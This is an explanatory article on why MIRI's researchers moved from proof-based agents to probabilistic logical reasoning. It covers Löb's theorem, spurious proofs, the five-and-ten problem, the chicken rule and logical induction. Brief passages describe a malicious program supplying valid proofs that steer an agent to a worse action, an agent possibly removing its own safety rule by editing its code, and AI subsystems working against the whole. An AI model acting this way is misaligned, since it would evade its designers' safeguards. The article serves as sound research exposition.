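# Why AI-safety researchers moved from proof-based agents to probabilistic logical reasoning

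## What a proof-based agent is

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for mathematical proofs of what each available action would lead to. Until about 2015, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI, used such programs as their model of an ideal decision-maker. Between 2015 and 2017, most of this work shifted to a model in which the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved. The subject belongs to mathematical logic and to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good.

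The usual way to make a good choice is to list the possible actions, work out how good the result of each would be, and take the best. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that this method runs into trouble when the decision-maker is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Such a program will select exactly one action, and its code already determines which. Asking what would happen if it selected another means asking what would follow from a logical impossibility, like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Claims of this kind are called logical counterfactuals, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of them. A proof-based agent avoids the need for such a theory. It evaluates each action using what it can prove from the assumption that it takes that action.

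### Programs and proofs as numbers

To prove anything about its own action, the agent needs a full description of itself. A program that contains its own source code sounds impossible, since the copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on for ever. The way out is to store a text once and use it twice. An English version runs:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

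Anyone who follows the instruction writes out a complete copy of it. A program that prints its own source code this way is called a quine. A program can also use the same technique to do calculations on its source code instead of printing it, and two programs can use it to refer to each other. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this always works for programs, and the diagonal lemma does the same for formulas of arithmetic. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" loosely for both.

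The proofs come from Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA's vocabulary covers only numbers, addition and multiplication, but this is enough to describe a run of a program. A run is a list of machine states, a number can encode each state, and a handful of numbers can encode a list of any length. *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* explains the standard encoding, which uses remainders. For example, dividing 577 by 7, 13 and 19 (each one more than 6, 12 and 18, the first three multiples of 6) leaves remainders of 3, 5 and 7, so the pair 577 and 6 can stand for the list 3, 5, 7. The Chinese remainder theorem ensures that a suitable pair exists for every list.

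"This program outputs 7" then becomes the claim that there are numbers encoding a list of machine states that begins with the program's starting state, follows the machine's rules at each step, and ends with the machine halted and 7 as its output. A() = 7 is short for this sentence, which would be enormous if written out in full. Whenever a program halts with output 7, PA can prove the sentence, if only by writing out the whole run.

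Proofs can be treated the same way. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it and a number can encode it. Logicians write □P, "box P", for the arithmetical sentence which means that some number encodes a valid PA proof of P. Provability logic is the study of the rules that □ follows.

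Searching for proofs in order is also mechanical. The program checks every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length, and discards those that are not proofs. The search eventually finds a proof of a sentence if one exists but otherwise runs forever, so an agent that must act needs a limit on the length of the proofs it examines. Many of the papers instead use an imaginary halting oracle, a device that determines in one step whether a given program ever stops. Since a search for a proof stops exactly when the proof exists, the oracle can determine whether a sentence is provable.

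### An agent choosing between $5 and $10

In the standard toy example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The two programs below are adapted from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. A is the agent, and U is the world, which outputs the amount the agent receives.

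```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    go through PA proofs up to length N, shortest first
    at the first proof of a sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)":
            if x > y: return 5
            else:     return 10
    if there is no such proof: return 5
```

The arrow is the logical "if … then", which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The last line of A makes $5 the default, so the agent can take the $10 only if it finds a proof.

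The source code of U alone is enough for a short proof. If A() = 10, the first test in U succeeds and U returns 10. If A() = 5, the first test fails, the second succeeds, and U returns 5. Together these steps prove the sentence that A is searching for, with x = 5 and y = 10. Since 5 is not greater than 10, A returns 10, and so does U.

That proof does not depend on how A works. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a December 2011 post that set out one of the early agents of this type, relies on the same feature, since the useful implications can be proved from the world program without examining the agent. PA may also contain a spurious proof, which is valid but shows the $10 to be the worse choice only because the agent does not take it. The shortest-first order matters because, in this simple world, it ensures that the agent finds the natural proof before any spurious one.

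The agent A has the source code of the world U, but it searches for proofs about U instead of running it because U calls A. If A ran U, U would run A, which would run U again, and neither would ever finish. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial from February 2015, explains that the world may run the agent, but the agent has to reason about the world abstractly.

The set-up is still odd, because U takes no input. Most formal models of choice treat the world as a function that takes the action as input, as a video game takes button presses, but U's output depends only on its code. *Controlling Constant Programs* acknowledges that a control problem with no control variable seems meaningless. But that code includes A's comparison of $5 with $10, and a proof-based agent has control only in the sense that U's output depends on the result of that comparison.

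### Löb's theorem

What the agent does depends on what PA can prove, and what PA can prove depends in turn on what the agent does. The main tool for reasoning about loops of this kind is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In words: if PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

PA can prove this fact about itself too, and the formalised version is the characteristic axiom of provability logic:

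□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem means that PA can prove □P → P only for those P that it can prove anyway, even though anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts □P → P for every P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

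The surprise is sharpest with a sentence that refers to itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Kurt Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and had shown that PA cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H equivalent to its own provability:

H ↔ □H.

H is a theorem of PA, even though it has no content beyond its own provability. At first, nothing appears to settle whether H is true. It is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and neither option appears to lead to a contradiction. The everyday counterpart, "this sentence is true", can be taken either way for the same reason. But one half of the equivalence is □H → H, which PA proves by construction, and Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves H.

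The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It needs three facts about the box:

- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- PA proves □P → □□P.

Assume that PA proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P", that is, L ↔ (□L → P). The following argument can be carried out inside PA. If L has a proof, then □L → P has a proof, because it is equivalent to L. □L also has a proof, because whatever is provable is provably provable, so P has a proof. This establishes □L → □P, and with the starting assumption it gives □L → P. Since that is equivalent to L, PA proves L. It follows that PA proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

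Löb's argument can look like a trick. In a 2021 essay for *Inference*, the philosopher Graham Priest shows that the same steps, with "true" in place of "provable", yield Curry's paradox, an apparent proof of anything. On the standard account, the paradox fails because no consistent theory of the ordinary kind can prove "S is true if and only if S" for every sentence S it can state. Löb's argument doesn't need that principle, since it assumes □P → P only for the one sentence at hand.

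The box also makes it easy to work out what an agent will do, because the calculation fits on one line and doesn't involve counting symbols in proofs. *From halting oracles to modal logic* treats a slightly simpler agent, which asks an oracle, for each action, whether PA proves that the action gets the best outcome. Let a mean "the agent takes the $10" and u mean "the world pays $10". With $5 as the fallback, the agent's code gives a ↔ □(a → u), and the world's code gives u ↔ a. PA can prove the second equivalence from the source code, so it also proves a → u. This makes □(a → u) true, so the agent takes the $10.

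Barasz and colleagues use the term "modal agents" for agents defined in this way by a formula of provability logic. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved a result in 1975 that ensures such a definition has exactly one solution, provided every mention of the agent's own action is inside a box. A mechanical procedure can also decide whether any given formula is a theorem of provability logic. Two members of Barasz's group wrote a program that checked their paper's results.

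### Why researchers wanted such agents

That tractability was a large part of the attraction. Soares and Fallenstein worry that tests alone cannot justify confidence in a very capable system, which may meet situations its programmers never imagined. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, given the task of designing an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks of its own circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They argue that one has to understand why an algorithm makes good decisions before expecting it to make them outside the test conditions, and that someone who cannot define the best decision even in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts towards it. They concede that a proof-based agent with a halting oracle could never run, but they wanted it as a definition. Because the definition is fully specified, one can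 prove theorems about the agent's behaviour and find exactly where the definition goes wrong.

Patrick LaVictoire acknowledged in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) that convenience was part of the reason for studying deterministic objects in formal systems, which are easier to prove things about. He compared the method to "looking first under the streetlight". He expected many of the phenomena to survive the addition of randomness and limited computing power, and could point to a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. One reader objected that nothing in AI or cognitive science suggests that agents work by deduction. That isn't a valid criticism of a definition, but it is relevant to LaVictoire's hope that the results would carry over to messier agents. A bounded version of one theorem is thin evidence that they would.

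The other attraction was that a proof-based agent can take account of copies and predictors of itself. The usual illustration is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two identical deterministic programs each choose, once and without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, evaluates an action by its causal effects alone. Neither program's choice causes the other's, so under this theory the twin cooperates with some probability p that is the same whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection for every value of p. Many decision theorists accept that recommendation because defection yields more whichever choice the twin makes. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because the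 two programs are identical and must therefore make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation yields more.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein follow a proof-based agent through the game. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It starts with a payoff of 3. There is no proof that cooperating yields 3, and none that defecting does, because a defector's twin defects too. The agent then moves on to 2. PA can prove from the source code that if A() = C, both players cooperate and the payoff is 2, so the agent cooperates. This reasoning would fail if PA could prove that the agent defects, because PA could then also prove that cooperating yields 3, since a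 false assumption implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein rely on a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen to rule this out for an agent that runs exactly this algorithm.

The agent's code does not mention a twin, but the agent can still account for one if PA can prove the two programs equivalent. Someone drawing a causal diagram of the game would have to notice that two boxes contain the same algorithm and link them, which is hard if the second copy is in another programming language. On this view, a predictor that runs the agent's code is one more place where the world calls A. Barasz and colleagues extended the idea to cooperation between programs that are not copies of each other.

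An agent that knows its own code and everything that follows from it cannot use probabilities to compare its actions. It gives probability 0 to every action it will not take, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the expected payoff conditional on an event of probability 0 is zero divided by zero. The implication A() = 5 → U() = 5, however, has a definite truth value whether or not the agent takes the $5.

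Researchers later moved from proofs to an approach in which the agent does not know everything that follows from its code. This is a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that logic settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out. For example, someone who has read a program's source code but has not run it may not know what it will output.

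## What changed between 2014 and 2017

MIRI already treated logical uncertainty as a central problem in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the institute's research agenda. They listed four problems in the design of a reliable agent:

- how an agent that is part of the world should learn about that world
- decision theory, including logical counterfactuals
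- logical uncertainty
- Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, such as an improved successor (the writer Vernor Vinge had stressed how hard such agents are to predict)

Soares and Fallenstein discussed proofs in two areas. In decision theory, they counted the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues among the promising recent results. For Vingean reflection, they proposed starting with agents that reason in formal logic, although they conceded that practical agents would eventually have to use logical uncertainty instead. They had two reasons for starting there. First, an agent about to build something smarter than itself needs very high confidence in the result, and engineers who need that much confidence, in autopilot software for instance, often use formal logic. Second, many of the difficulties that Gödel's theorem causes had also appeared in early systems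 that combined logic with probability, so work on the simpler case was likely to carry over.

AI-safety researchers expected their other problems to depend on logical uncertainty. They argued that almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning would involve it, and that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals seemed to require a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. The later shift was in how much effort researchers put into each problem and which tools they used for decision theory.

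### The changes of 2015 and 2016

The shift toward probabilistic logical reasoning had begun by 2015. Soares, MIRI's executive director, had expected modest progress on logical uncertainty that year and afterwards judged it sizable. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, assessed MIRI in 2016, MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, one, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic, and none was about how a proof-based agent chooses an action.

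That sample leans towards newer work because Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff, partly to avoid older collaborations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the modal-agents paper and also advised Open Philanthropy. Still, one of the four results on logical uncertainty was a 2015 draft by Vanessa Kosoy, which came before MIRI announced any change of direction.

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half of its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time for at least a year on the safety of systems that resemble present-day machine learning. They began with eight problems, none of which concerned proofs or logical uncertainty. One was how a classifier can detect when its training data don't settle how to classify a case. For example, if every tank in the training pictures is under a cloudy sky and every picture without a tank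 is sunny, the classifier should flag a picture of a tank in sunshine as ambiguous and request clarification.

Taylor gave two reasons for the new programme. First, recent progress in deep learning suggested that relatively simple neural networks could be very powerful, so it was worth asking what would follow if similar methods led to general AI. Second, the new problems were closer to mainstream research than MIRI's recent work in logical uncertainty and game theory, which would make collaboration easier. The programme therefore departed from the probabilistic work as much as from the proof-based work.

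In July, MIRI said that it would divide its time about equally between the new programme and the 2014 agenda. It also retitled the older agenda, previously called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, to make the relation between the two clearer, and now referred to that work as agent foundations. The machine-learning programme was meant for a future in which advanced AI is developed fairly soon and from existing methods, while agent foundations relied on fewer assumptions about when and how advanced AI would appear.

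In MIRI's August 2016 strategy update, Soares made Vingean reflection a lower priority. He thought there had been no major theoretical breakthrough on it since late 2012, when Fallenstein developed a technique called model polymorphism. That was about two years before he and Fallenstein put the problem on the 2014 agenda. The people building a theorem prover that reasons about its own logic had learned a good deal about implementation, but Soares doubted that easy theoretical gains remained without further progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory.

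Those two areas, by contrast, had made steady gains, as had the study of how an agent learns about a world that contains it. Six researchers were to concentrate on them: Benya and Kaya Fallenstein, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Soares's doubts were about reasoning about successors, and he did not say that proof-based decision theory had stalled.

In September 2016, MIRI released *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor. The paper describes a computable but very inefficient method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. A good reasoner should notice both logical patterns, such as that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and statistical ones, such as that each digit seems to turn up about a tenth of the time in the decimal expansion of π. MIRI had simple methods for doing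 either, but they seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both at once, an open problem that MIRI had described about six months earlier. Soares was "cautiously optimistic" that it would improve understanding of decision theory and counterfactual reasoning.

The following month, a questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum said that MIRI's strategy had changed dramatically. Soares, answering for MIRI (2016), disagreed. He said that the priorities were largely those he had named a year before, and that Garrabrant had since made serious progress on two or perhaps three of the open problems. He attributed the machine-learning programme to new researchers who had arrived with their own perspectives.

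Taylor's answers in the same session fit that account. She found machine-learning systems easy to think about because they are concrete, and she would have struggled to think about AI safety without considering how people might train the AI. She also argued that the case where advanced AI came soon was more neglected, because researchers would have done less safety work by then.

### Probability in place of provability

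MIRI described the move from proof to probability most plainly in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017), writing that its recent work in decision theory used probability and topological fixed points "in settings where we used to use provability".

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, and topology guarantees one for a wide class of continuous functions. This helps with self-reference. If a program reads a prediction of its own output and does the opposite, a "yes" or "no" prediction will always be wrong. But if the prediction is a probability p that the program outputs "yes", and the program outputs "yes" with probability 1 − p, then p = 1/2 is exactly right because it is the fixed point of 1 − p.

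MIRI named logical inductors and reflective oracles as tools for this kind of work. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. When any definite answer would be wrong, it answers at random.

MIRI made the change because most of its progress on Vingean reflection had come from these techniques. Soares's yearly scores for each research area are consistent with this. He scored each area by the largest result he saw in it, with 1 for limited progress, 3 for modest and 5 for sizable.

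| Research area | 2015: predicted / actual | 2016: predicted / actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of human error | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 |

Soares lowered the priority of Vingean reflection in 2016, expecting only limited progress on it that year, and ended up scoring that progress 4. *Logical Induction* included a result about a reasoner's trust in its own future beliefs. Researchers seem to have made progress on the problem once they had a better theory of logical uncertainty, one of the conditions Soares had named in August.

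The scores are one man's judgement of his own institute, and they give less support to the change of tools in decision theory itself. Decision theory scored 3 in 2015 and 2016, and 3 again in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), so by this measure it progressed no faster with probabilistic tools than before. The case for the new tools rested on how they had helped with a related problem.

A more critical reason appears in a comment on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes a game in which modal agents read each other's source code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The article leaves open whether any modal agent is the best player in a useful sense. An ideal player would never cooperate with an opponent that defects, and would secure mutual cooperation wherever possible.

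An agent called TrollBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, a program that always defects. An agent can therefore win TrollBot's cooperation only by letting DefectBot exploit it, so no player can fully meet the ideal.

The commenter thought the evidence now pointed away from "any deeply useful form of optimality" for these agents. The commenter also found provability logic more restrictive than logical inductors, so they did most of their current thinking about decision theory with logical inductors. Modal combat remained a way to study and illustrate a few basic concepts, but it was not essential to MIRI's research direction.

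The comment's author and exact date are uncertain. It refers to logical inductors, so it dates from 2016 or later, and the writer evidently worked on decision theory and knew MIRI's plans. The comment carries less authority than a strategy update, but it does identify a fault in the modal agents themselves. The commenter gave no example to support the charge of restrictiveness, but Arbital's article gives one. Provability logic has no quantifiers, so its formulas cannot make a claim about every number or every opponent at once.

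### From proof to probability, and from logic to learning

The move from proof to probability overlapped with a move from logic to learning, but the two involved partly different people and reasons. Garrabrant and his co-authors contributed most to the move to probability, and Demski and the Fallensteins worked on the same group of problems. They all continued to use logic. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about what programs output, and learns from proofs as they arrive.

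Kosoy's theoretical work moved from logic to learning theory, the mathematics of how well and how fast an algorithm can learn from data. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, she built on logical induction but worked entirely within learning theory. MIRI credited her with showing that the methods were useful for predicting sequences unrelated to logic.

Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch took up learning in another sense, studying how to make machine-learning systems safe. Taylor and Critch had also co-written *Logical Induction*, and LaVictoire had co-written the modal-agents paper with Christiano. By early 2017, Christiano was at OpenAI and pursuing a different direction from MIRI's, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

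During 2017 MIRI reduced its focus on its machine-learning programme, which it had found "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the researchers working on it moved to other projects. Work on agent foundations continued, and Garrabrant regrouped it under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Subsystem alignment was new, and concerned parts of an AI system that might come to work against the whole.

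In decision theory, MIRI's most significant results of 2017 included "cooperative oracles" and a version of the converse Lawvere problem. The problem is whether a topological space can index every continuous function from itself to the numbers between 0 and 1. Both continued the work on fixed points that MIRI had described in April.

MIRI's published work is a less complete guide to its research from early 2017, when MIRI began withholding a growing share of its results out of concern that some might speed up the development of advanced AI. It also began new projects that relied more on programming and experiment. The published scores for 2017 cover only its public research.

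The reasons for the two moves also differed. By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff expected general AI sooner than they had before, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players with few new ideas. They decided to give more weight to futures in which advanced AI resembles present-day machine learning. This is a reason to study learning systems, but not to prefer logical inductors to proof-based agents, since neither resembles such a system. MIRI cited the success of the new techniques as the reason for moving from proof to probability. In its strategy updates of August 2016 and April 2017, it mentioned neither spurious proofs nor the amount of computation proof search requires.

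## When a valid proof recommends the worse action

Researchers had been discussing spurious proofs since at least 2011, well before the move to probability. These proofs can arise because a proof-based agent searches for if-then sentences, written with an arrow, and such a sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the $5, both "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000" are true.

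Every step in a spurious proof is valid, and a perfect proof checker would pass it. An unsound proof, by contrast, contains a bad step or starts from a false axiom, and may reach a false conclusion. The spurious proof's conclusion is true, but only because the agent does not take the action in question. The agent then mistakenly treats that conclusion as a prediction of what it would receive if it took the $10.

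### The five-and-ten problem

The earlier $5-and-$10 agent acted on the first proof it found. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks even safer, because it takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better:

```
A():
    search PA proofs up to length N for a sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)", with x > y
    if there is one: return 5
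    else:            return 10
```

The world U is unchanged and pays whatever the agent takes. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The following argument can be carried out inside PA, using only the two source codes:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. Since A() = 5, U fails its first test, passes its second and returns 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
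4. Since A() = 5, the claim A() = 10 is false. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

PA thus proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. This proof of P does not depend on the supposition in line 1. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Line 2 assumes that N is large enough for the search to reach the proof. Because the search is limited, the argument also needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem. An agent with a very small N finds no proof and takes the $10, while one with a large N always takes the $5, so more searching leads this agent to a worse choice.

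Simplifying P makes the derivation less mysterious. PA can prove from U's code that taking the $10 pays $10, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" can be true only if the agent does not take the $10. P therefore amounts to "A() ≠ 10", or equivalently "A() = 5". Leaving the length limit aside, the agent takes the $5 if and only if there is a proof that it does. The statement that it takes the $5 has the same form as Henkin's sentence, H ↔ □H, and is true for the same reason, by Löb's theorem.

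Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since the code treats the two bills differently. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the same failure for an agent that finds one provable payoff for each action and then compares them. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family these agents belong to.) Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and therefore that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. If the agent finds that proof before the proof that taking the $10 pays $10, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. So a proof that the agent takes the $5 would make it take the $5. Since PA can prove this implication, it follows by Löb's theorem that PA proves the agent takes the $5.

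This version also assumes that PA can prove, from the agent's search order, that the agent finds the spurious implication first. The assumption cannot hold for both bills, because the same reasoning would then also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

### A proof supplied by someone else

An agent that does not search for proofs itself, but only checks proofs that it receives, is no safer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post from March 2012, credits Benya Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and constructs such a case. A program Q supplies the proof:

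```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some action a and payoff u, that
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u":
            return a
    otherwise: decide by some other method
```

The quoted sentence says that action a yields u and that no other action yields more, which sounds like a good reason to choose a. A finished proof could not mention itself, because it would have to be long enough to contain its own text, so Q is a program instead.

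A malicious designer can write Q so that A takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. If X has a proof, Q finds it, A checks it and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof.

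A's checking doesn't help here, because the proof is valid. The post concludes that guaranteeing valid arguments is not enough to make a proof searcher safe, since valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions.

### Why a harder world favours the spurious proof

A designer could choose not to build a searcher that sabotages the agent, as Q does. The post's more worrying claim is that a badly behaved searcher can arise by accident.

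Suppose that U performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A natural proof that the better action pays $10 has to follow that calculation or find a shortcut through it, so the proof becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it has to work out the payoff only of the action the agent ends up taking. The implication about the other action is trivially true because the agent doesn't take that action. An agent that searches for the shortest proofs first and acts on the first one it finds took the $10 in the simple world, but it takes the $5 if the calculation in the $10 branch is laborious enough.

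This can happen without anyone intending it. In the post's example, a designer has the agent look first at actions that are likely to have shorter proofs, which is a sensible way to save time. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that replacing the world with one that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict can make the shortest proof spurious. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the world's code is written, even when the reward for each action is unchanged.

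The same mechanism can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. If the laborious branch yields 0 instead of 10, the agent may correctly avoid it because of a spurious proof that does not use the calculation.

### Repairs

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, from 2010, describes an agent that predates all these examples and avoids the fault. It collects every implication of the form "action a leads to payoff u" that it can prove within a length limit, then takes the action with the highest payoff on the list. A spurious proof that the $10 pays $0 does no harm, because the natural proof that it pays $10 is also on the list, and the agent goes by the higher payoff. A proof that inflates the payoff of the $5 cannot mislead the agent either, because the agent would then take the $5 and receive only $5, and PA would have proved a false implication.

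This repair therefore ensures that the agent gets the payoff it acts on, which is at least as high as any payoff it can prove for any action. PA can still prove misleading implications about actions the agent rejects. One reader of the 2010 post pointed out that a list entry giving a rejected action a payoff of 5 has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found it.

The *5-and-10* entry in the LessWrong wiki describes how this kind of agent might still go wrong. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, because the $10 is worth more. "I take the $5" is then false and implies any payoff, however large, so the agent concludes that it should take the $5. But to prove that it will never take the $5, an agent with an unlimited search would have to prove that it will never find a proof of an inflated payoff for the $5. It would find one if PA were inconsistent, so ruling this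 out means proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent, so the agent cannot complete the argument.

Searching outcomes from best to worst is a variant of the same idea. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which cooperated with its twin, searches in this order and takes the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome being checked. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. Because the agent checks the best outcome first, it would either take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So a spurious proof of this kind can exist only if the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

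The chicken rule is meant to prevent these misleading proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If PA does, the agent takes the action immediately. Otherwise, it looks for payoffs. Suppose PA proved that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10. PA also proves from the world's code that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10, so PA would prove that the agent does not take it. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, this never happens, so the only payoff the agent finds for taking the $10 is $10.

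The agent never has to act on the rule, but having it blocks every proof that the agent will not take some action, along with every implication that depends on such a proof. Benson-Tilsen, who credits Vladimir Nesov with the rule, was not happy with it. The agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

### How brittle the repaired agent is

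The charge of brittleness is that PA proves misleading implications about the agent's actions, the agent acts on them, and small details of the proof search determine whether this happens.

Löb's theorem shows that the first claim is true of the unrepaired agents, and the claim can remain true after a repair. Whether the second claim is true depends on how the agent chooses among the implications it has proved. It is true of an agent that stops at the first proof, or at any proof favouring the $5, but false of an agent that takes the highest provable payoff, if its search can find the natural proof.

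A halting oracle removes that proviso, because the agent can then find a proof of any length, and a laborious calculation in the $10 branch makes no difference. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* defines such an agent in provability logic, with no chicken rule. The agent finds every provable implication from an action to an outcome and takes the action that implies the best outcome. The post leaves as an exercise the short proof that spurious implications never leave the agent worse off. The agent takes the action in the implication it selects, so if PA is sound, it gets the outcome in that implication, and no other provable outcome is better. If each action provably leads to its real outcome, the agent has therefore done as well as it could.

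One reader noticed that such an agent may still prove spurious implications. If $10 is the highest possible payoff and the agent considers the $10 bill first, PA can prove that it takes the $10, and therefore that taking the $5 would also pay $10. The agent still takes the $10, so this proof does no harm, and only harmful spurious proofs need to be eliminated. Another reader saw that the chicken rule was now implicit, because if the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action would have a very good outcome, and so would have reason to take it.

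The critics have a better case for their claim about small details. Benson-Tilsen studied agents with a halting oracle that test possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one that PA proves. He showed that the agent's choice depends only on the real payoffs, the payoff it tests first for each action, and the rule for breaking ties. If the agent tests payoffs upwards from $0 for both bills, his theorem implies that it takes whichever bill the tie-breaking rule favours, even if that is the $5 rather than the $10.

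Within this class of agents, the only strategy that guarantees the best result in every world is to start testing each action at a payoff at least as high as any possible one, or at infinity. PA can prove that an action has an infinite payoff only if it proves that the agent does not take the action, so this first test has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the agent starts lower for some action, there is a world in which that action has the highest payoff and the agent never takes it. Benson-Tilsen sums this up as "playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win". A safe design exists and is simple to describe, but designs that differ from it only slightly can fail.

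If an agent could distinguish real implications from spurious ones directly, the order in which it searched for proofs would not matter. One reader of the 2011 post suggested treating an implication as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its first part is false. The reply was that changing the formal system could make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee would still depend on details of the order in which proofs come up.

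*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* goes further, with a case in which there is no proof that the agent refuses the action. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then it must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10. PA can verify that the agent found this proof, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. PA cannot prove that the agent refuses action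 1, because that would mean proving that some sentence has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA would again be proving its own consistency.

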